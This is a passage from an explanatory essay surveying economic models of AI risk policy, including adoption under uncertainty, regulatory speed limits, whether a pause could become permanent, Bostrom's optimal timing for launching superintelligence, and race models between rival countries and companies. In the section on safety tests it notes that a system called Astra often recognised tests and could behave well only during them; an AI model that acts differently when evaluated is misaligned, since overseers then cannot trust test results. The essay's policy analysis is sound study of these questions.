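In the example, society either adopts the technology or does not. Often the choice is instead how much of something to use, such as how much fossil fuel to burn, and then the prospect of better knowledge can favour using more of it now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientific progress reveals how severe the damage will be. People who expect to learn this can consume more today because they can plan to cut back if the damage will be severe. But they may then have to cut back sharply, which is a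 reason to consume less today.

The balance depends on risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike gambles, and on prudence, which measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues proved that expected knowledge leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

Here u is people's wellbeing from consumption, and the primes mark its derivatives. With the preferences in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets model, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. But long-run survival in the model requires γ above 1. So the preferences that would make a rich society buy safety would also make it take fewer early precautions when it expects to learn more.

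This conflict is less serious for extinction than for pollution, because nobody can cut back after extinction. Still, it shows that expecting to know more later is not always a reason for caution. In a chapter on climate change and similar problems, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility favours keeping options open, but conclude that the economic case for doing so is weak once other effects are considered.

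### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also use a technology in some places while it waits to learn whether to use it in others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back and suffer lasting damage. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a known average rate, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. With a starting chance m₀ and an arrival rate of 5% a year, the chance after t quiet years is

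m(t) = m₀e^(−0.05t) / (m₀e^(−0.05t) + 1 − m₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. The chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster, 3.3% after 40 and 1.2% after 60.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds its expected loss that year from being caught by a disaster. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, so at the start the chance of being caught is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. The least dangerous sectors switch first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the last sectors switch after about 40 years.

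If it grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 500. The long-run benefits grow in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them.

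This result depends heavily on growth staying just below the discount rate forever. It also requires the damage to exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The model supports slow adoption but not a pause in development, because the new technology in the model keeps improving at full speed while most sectors hold back from using it. Keeping AI out of schools and banks for 40 years would not help if the danger came from a system inside the laboratory that built it.

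Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can slow adoption, but a single rate for all sectors cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and would then be among the first to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and bars high-risk sectors from using it until it has a longer safe record.

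### Learning through use

In that model, the safe record builds up at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where regulators discover harm only if people use the technology. Misinformation and disruption to schools, for example, depend on how millions of people respond to AI, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

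An example with Gans's set-up shows why learning from use can reverse the argument for delay. Suppose a technology yields 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10 in each period of use. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. Now suppose full adoption reveals after one period whether the technology is harmful, and society can then withdraw it. At a 15% chance of harm, the first period is worth 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5 on average, but the second is worth 0.85 because society continues only if the technology is harmless. The total is 0.35, so adoption is worthwhile, and it remains so up to a chance of harm of about 18%.

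If society cannot withdraw the technology, a partial trial may be best. Suppose that adopting at half scale gives a 50% chance of detecting any harm. At a 10% chance of harm, full adoption and refusal are both worth zero on average. Starting at half scale and then moving to full adoption unless signs of harm appear is worth 0.225, because a timely warning limits the damage to half scale.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
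|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

The table compares first-period adoption with what regulators would do if they could not learn. Optimists are regulators who would adopt without further information, and pessimists are those who would refuse.

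Gans is concerned mainly with misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. His results suit such harms but apply poorly to extinction. He assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial does little harm, but a single engineered pathogen or uncontrolled AI system might cause the whole catastrophe. Small trials are useful against existential risk only if dangerous technologies first cause accidents that people can survive and recognise as warnings.

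In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether to release an AI system at once or test it on a limited scale, then uses any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe developers' private expectations. For an existential risk, however, the trial itself must be safe.

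### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a quota on a technology's total scale that changes as the regulator learns. In their 2026 model, people learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time, and increases in scale are irreversible. A company knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener to expand, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

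The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and makes that path the company's upper limit. It raises the limit faster after good news and holds it down after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their model's assumptions, no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might know and want. If the company goes slower than the limit, it probably has private information that leads it to expect trouble. Society would suffer at least as much from that trouble, so it also benefits from the company's caution.

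They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon. A regulator that had promised to stop forever at a certain scale, for example, would have reason to break that promise if the technology turned out to be safe.

The theorem supports pacing as a form of regulation, but does not show how fast is too fast. To set a limit, regulators still have to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how quickly they will learn more. If the danger looks great enough, the limit may be a temporary pause on expansion.

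Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI has not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. Their verdict is reasonable for the systems built since then, but that record is weaker evidence about still more powerful systems, particularly if they can hide dangerous behaviour during tests. The letter may also have been reasonable when people signed it, because they had to judge the danger without knowing how the next three years would go.

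### Would a pause become permanent?

A pause keeps options open only if people can end it. In November 2026 the researcher Katja Grace argued that a pause in AI development was unlikely to become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay posted the same month on the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argued that restarting would be difficult because AI progress depends on steady improvements in computer chips and on growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. wolajacy wrote that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

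The argument about investment is a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one. If chips kept improving, an AI system that only the richest companies can afford today would eventually become affordable to many others. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review of the debate, describes the opposite worry, known as compute overhang. Hardware would improve during a pause, and companies would then rush to use it, causing a sudden jump in progress instead of a gradual one. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because companies cannot rush back into a field that their investors have abandoned.

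OpenAI's pause over Astra ended within weeks. Rodriguez explains that companies find it hard to hold back for long because every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. But a short pause by one company is weak evidence about a long pause that governments impose on everybody. An agreement strong enough to stop all the rivals would remove much of the pressure to restart, and its supporters might keep demanding further proof of safety.

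Governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what conditions would end a pause, as Munthe recommends for precautions in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue from 2026, proposes that the United States and China set "green lines", control measures that would allow development to resume once in place. The dialogue's supporter of a pause admits that the plan could still turn into a more extreme rejection of technology. Green lines would help most if researchers could realistically meet them and outsiders could check the results.

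The risk of a permanent pause matters more when the benefits would last longer, and less when the danger is greater. In the two-period example, waiting for a conclusive test is better than adopting now unless the chance of never restarting exceeds 52%. If the benefits would last 50 periods, a chance of only about 1% makes waiting worse, because a permanent halt loses all of them. That threshold rises to about 21% if the chance that the technology is unsafe is 10% instead of 1.5%. At Irving's 50%, adopting now is worse than never adopting, so even a high chance of a permanent pause is no reason to go ahead. wolajacy could reply that superintelligence would bring far more than 50 periods' worth of benefits, and that large enough benefits would favour going ahead even at 50%.

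## What delay costs

How much harm a long delay does depends on whose losses count, and Bostrom has calculated the answer on two views, 23 years apart. On an impersonal view, the loss is mostly future lives that never begin, and even a small gain in safety outweighs it. A person-affecting view instead counts the people who die while they wait, and saving them can justify taking a considerable risk.

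### Lives that never begin

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many possible lives are lost while starlight goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live at once, and about 10¹⁴ possible lives would be lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ possible lives a century.

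Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. The future could last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

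This comparison assumes that survival leads to a very long future. If the hazard instead stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect only another 1,000 years, and a percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of ten years.

It also assumes that the delay itself is safe. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, each year of waiting carries that chance of losing everything, whereas the postponement itself loses only a billionth of a billion-year future. On the impersonal view, then, nearly all the expected loss from delay comes from state risk and very little from wasted starlight.

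Some people distrust the whole approach because the stakes are so large. In 2013 Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ lives to come. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls warning in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally. They could use it to demand almost any sacrifice from people now alive, including a delay of many generations, for a gain in safety too small to measure.

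### When to stop waiting

Suppose people can launch a powerful technology whenever they like. If it works, it ends all other existential risk, and if it fails, humanity dies out. Let μ be the background hazard rate and p(t) the chance of failure at time t. The chance of long-run survival is

S(t) = exp(−μt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until superintelligence is launched, because the background hazard accumulates, but raises the chance that the launch succeeds if safety research is making progress. The best time to launch is when the annual percentage increase in the chance of success equals the annual background hazard. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits this rule to a 2021 model by D. Binder.

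If research cuts p at a constant proportional rate r, the rule becomes r × p/(1 − p) = μ, so people should launch once p falls to μ/(μ + r). The waits in this table start from a 20% chance of failure.

| Background hazard | Yearly cut in the chance of failure | Launch when it reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 9% | 79 years |
| 1% a year | 10% | 9% | 8 years |

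In the first row, waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%, even though 29 years of background hazard carry a 3% chance of catastrophe.

If research makes no progress, the rule is to launch the technology at once, even with a 90% chance of failure, because a hazard that never falls eventually makes extinction certain. That rule suits only someone who values nothing but indefinite survival. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect another thousand years without the technology, and most people would give those years some weight.

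### The threshold for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

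The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If medicine kept everyone at that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

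(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success added only 20 years, the calculation would be 1 − 40/60, and the threshold would fall to about 33%.

The general version also allows for better lives. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the risk after a successful one. A person facing a constant risk m lives for 1/m more years on average. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. The launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

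x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Quality of life after success | Threshold with 1,400 years left | Threshold with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show that anyone should launch now rather than later. Similarly, a patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

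### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's timing model assumes that the chance of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. With r again as the rate at which research cuts the danger, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the chance of failure reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With m₀ at 1/40 and a 10% yearly cut in the danger, this is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delays for many combinations, including these:

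| Yearly cut in the chance of failure | 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

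(A reader noticed that the published table misprints the 31.4 as 14.3.) The longest waits come when the initial danger is high and progress is slow but real. Waits are shorter when research is fast, because the danger soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because people die waiting for improvements that hardly help them.

The two moral views imply very different waits for the same technology. Suppose its chance of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and humanity's background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. The impersonal rule is then to wait 29 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%, while the person-affecting rule is to wait eight months and launch at 19%. The waits differ because the person-affecting rule is based on each person's yearly risk of death, which is 25 times humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

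Part of that difference comes from assuming a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, which gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, whereas the actual toll is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year (0.8%). With 0.8% in the formula, people should launch when the risk from launching reaches about 6%, which takes 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

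The expected death tolls from a long delay and from haste are also closer than the thresholds suggest. If deaths continued at today's rate, a 29-year wait would lead to about 2.1 billion deaths on average, including those expected from the remaining 4% chance of extinction. Launching immediately with a 20% chance of killing everyone would kill 1.6 billion on average. Someone who puts even modest weight on humanity's future could reasonably accept the higher toll for a much better chance of survival.

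### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Three further assumptions change the best delay. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the row above it and adds one.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
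| Life after success is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| People dislike gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries far more than the value of the years just ahead. But if life after success would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because people want the improvement sooner.

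The better life would be after launch, the shorter the best delay, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is never best when the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. Larger benefits strengthen the reason to launch eventually, but they also mean that more could be lost by launching too early. This limits the argument that superintelligence would be so beneficial that we should go ahead even at a 50% risk. Large enough benefits make going ahead better than a permanent ban, but not better than waiting while safety improves.

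Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once. He models this risk aversion with estimates from health economics, which imply that the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. If value grows with the 0.74th power of lifespan, as he assumes, the basic threshold falls only from 97% to 93%.

Even with this caution included, launching at the best time can be extremely dangerous. If the initial risk is at least 50% and falls by 10% a year, people launch when the chance that everyone dies is still about 21%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they launch when it is about 4%. The speed of safety research therefore affects the final danger more than this amount of risk aversion does.

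### Pausing once the system exists

Researchers might learn much faster once they have the actual system to study. They could test it in confined settings and use its abilities to help with the safety work. Bostrom assumes that the risk would at first fall at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve, which reduces it by nearly half in total. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

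In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk today is 50%, the best policy is to pause for about 16 months after the system exists and launch it when the risk has fallen to about 20%. If today's risk is 5%, the best pause lasts less than four months. If it is 95%, the pause lasts five years.

If people could also control when the system arrives, they would often do best to build it quickly and then pause before launching it, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 20% today, the best plan in this scenario is to build the system immediately and pause for 16 months, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

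The advice to pause late is more convincing than the advice to hurry beforehand. Bostrom chose the size of the burst, and nobody has measured it. His model also assumes that the only loss from faster development is the safety research that would have been done in the extra years. But haste might also make the system more dangerous, or leave governments without the laws and inspectors they need to enforce a pause. OpenAI's pause over Astra lasted only weeks, so a company that hurries may not wait the 16 months that would justify its speed.

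The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the waiting period is. If the death rate doubled when the system arrived, perhaps because weaker AI had spread biological weapons, the best pause for a 20% initial risk would fall from about nine months to four. If medicine had already lowered the death rate to that of healthy young adults, the best pause for a 50% initial risk would rise from 16 months to over six years.

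### What tests add

Safety tests have option value because people can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk takes one of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. In his model, researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that a system is safe, but repeated failures show that a system is very dangerous.

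| Scenario | Average wait without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System in 5 years, 5% yearly progress | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| System now, 10% yearly progress after the burst | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the first scenario, tests make people more patient. In the second, good results let them launch two years sooner on average, with slightly more risk. Tests improve the expected outcome in both, but only by 1% to 3%, because Bostrom assumes that they are infrequent and insensitive. Even so, he may overestimate their value, because his model assumes that systems don't fake their results. A dangerous system that could recognise tests, as Astra often did, might behave well only during them and pass repeatedly.

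### Who should want to hurry

The best launch date differs among people now alive. If the danger falls by 10% a year, then under the timing formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 48% for someone with 10 years left to live, but 13% for someone with 60. People in poverty or pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that the best date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worse off.

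People who believe that about 70 years make a full life may resist this conclusion. On that view, an early launch puts the young at risk of a serious loss, while the old have already had most of what matters. Bostrom replies that long lives seem less valuable today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

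The study shows that many old people value life highly even when they are ill, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom accepts that concern for grandchildren favours delay, but points out that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

### How much risk growth could justify

Advanced AI might make people richer without making them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. In the simplest version, as Houlden summarizes it, society chooses in advance how long to leave the AI on, and growth stops when society switches it off.

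Leaving aside what people consume during the growth years, one more year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The right-hand side is then 10. If people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, they should switch the AI on. As they get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so the left-hand side rises until they should switch it off. How soon this happens depends on γ, which in the Kuznets model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

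| γ | Years to run the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |

A change in γ that economists would find hard to measure lowers the extinction risk a society would accept for growth from one in three to one in 25. The preferences that lead a rich society to spend on safety in the Kuznets model also make it much less willing to risk extinction for growth.

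Medical gains change the result because people who have enough goods still want to live longer. Bostrom reports that in Jones's model, AI that lowers death rates greatly increases the total risk worth taking. Suppose AI cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of a life rises from 50 (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015) times the value of a year, so a one-off risk of up to 25% is acceptable whatever the value of γ. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on longer lives rather than greater wealth.

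The same high value of life is a reason to spend heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. Such spending could speed up safety research, which in Bostrom's model makes the launch much safer. A society that cares only about living people should therefore spend this money before it accepts a 20% risk to save time.

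### Killing 97% to extend the lives of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. A critic replied that a plan to kill 97% of humanity for certain, and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, would then pass his test. The plan raises the average remaining life of people now alive from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would find it monstrous.

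The critic added that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations. If 3% of people survive, they can rebuild and have descendants, but with a 97% chance that everyone dies, humanity probably ends. Choosing the survivors by lottery would give each person a 3% chance of living in either case, so unequal chances cannot explain why the certain killing seems worse.

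Bostrom answered that the simple threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also saw a possible moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technological progress to continue, and noted that some people object to very unequal outcomes even after a fair lottery. His first point is correct, but it means the 97% figure cannot justify a launch without a further moral argument. His moral distinction depends on treating the launch as something people merely allow, whereas a company that switches on a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone does so deliberately.

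### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to study existing people first and leave future generations for later. He fears that AI companies will use the results to justify moving faster, whatever qualifications the paper contains. In the discussion beneath the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He regards it as one part of a more plausible outlook and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies.

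To test how much the omission matters, a reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the chance of catastrophe at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom had considered. The short delays Bostrom found therefore depend on people caring almost nothing about whether humanity continues after them.

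Bostrom defended the narrower view as closer to how governments behave, because they spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Another participant replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends. The difference matters because, by the reader's calculation, a little concern is enough to change the best policy.

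Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what people want. He expects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Before anyone builds superintelligence, he wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this demand hard to dismiss, because a patient normally decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom replies that analysing the risks can help people choose, whoever has the right to decide.

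Consent is a better guide to who may decide than to how long to wait. Even a majority that voted to launch would be risking the lives of people who voted no. A pause also affects people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would accept the risk of a launch. But a pause leaves these patients with an illness they already have, while a launch puts healthy people in danger of sudden death.

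### Doubts about very long lives

Bostrom's thresholds assume that successful superintelligence would soon keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. But treatments might take decades to develop and distribute, or reach only the rich. Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates slowly, because new medicines must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

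The basic threshold remains substantial even if the benefits are later or much less certain. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, it would fall from 97% to about 95%. If success had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, it would be 77%, and at a 1% chance it would be 25%. The last two figures are also the average thresholds if only a tenth or a hundredth of people received the treatment, though the people left out would have no reason to accept any risk for it.

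Failure might also be worse than death. Another participant in the discussion feared that powerful people could use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the threshold would fall below 49%. Worse or longer suffering would lower it further.

Life without superintelligence may also be better than Bostrom assumes. Researchers might slow ageing with ordinary medicine or more limited AI. Some people hope that cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures after death, will let future doctors revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

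One critic complained that Bostrom examines what a medical breakthrough would change without estimating how likely it is. The likelihood matters because the highest acceptable risk of launching superintelligence depends on how much life people would give up by not launching it. If ordinary medicine had an even chance of giving people now alive 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

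## Restraint among rivals

Bostrom's timing models treat the launch of superintelligence as one choice by one decision-maker. In practice, several companies and at least two governments are pushing AI forward, and each has to consider what the others will do if it waits. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) illustrates this problem with a variation on the history of the first atomic bomb. In this version, the Manhattan Project's scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1% and need ten more years of study to settle the question. The project's leaders would want all of humanity to wait, but they would fear that Hitler would not, and they might test the bomb anyway to prevent a German monopoly.

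### A race between two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this kind of choice. Two countries each decide whether to pause AI development or advance. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4. If both make the same choice, they share control equally, and if only one advances, it takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs to each country are then

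- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- advance alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- pause alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6
- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can change rivals' incentives, because a country that races alone also endangers itself. The first row of this table uses Gan's numbers, and the other two change only the risks.

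| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | Both pause | Advance alone | Pause alone | Both advance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Advance, whatever the rival does |
| 35% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | Do the same as the rival |
| 35% | 60% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Once a country racing alone faces a risk above 34%, it no longer gains by cheating on a pause. The countries then need only enough trust to stop together. If control were worth less than 2 instead of 4, each country would do best to pause even at Gan's original risks. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so nobody can tell from this example which game the United States and China are playing.

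Statements by company leaders don't settle which game the companies are playing either. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The two games differ in whether a company would keep a promise to pause if it could secretly break it.

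Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Their model gives racing a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and the outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be. If states think it bad enough, both pause without any agreement. If they think it somewhat less bad, they face the trust problem in the table's second row, and if they think it less bad still, they race. In an asymmetric case, the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level and the winner takes everything.

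Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks small, but they think it is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is good evidence of what voters think, but weaker evidence of how a government in the middle of a race would weigh the risk.

### Cutting corners on safety

Rivals also choose how carefully to proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. If it doesn't, disaster follows for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as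 bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en).

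(If μ is at least en, teams take every precaution.) More teams and more enmity therefore mean more danger. There is less danger when ability matters more, because cutting corners then brings less advantage. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
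| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Competing teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know its position can only weigh the average case, which gives it less reason to do so. This result assumes that teams choose once and never react to each other, so it is a poor guide to a race that lasts for years.

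### Whether rivals can see each other stop

Information about a rival becomes useful when companies can react to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good. A company gains from advancing as long as the percentage rise in its profits exceeds the hazard. Past that point, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each company immediately sees what the other does, neither goes further, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow.

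If the news travels too slowly, both companies can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. When each company thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone). At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

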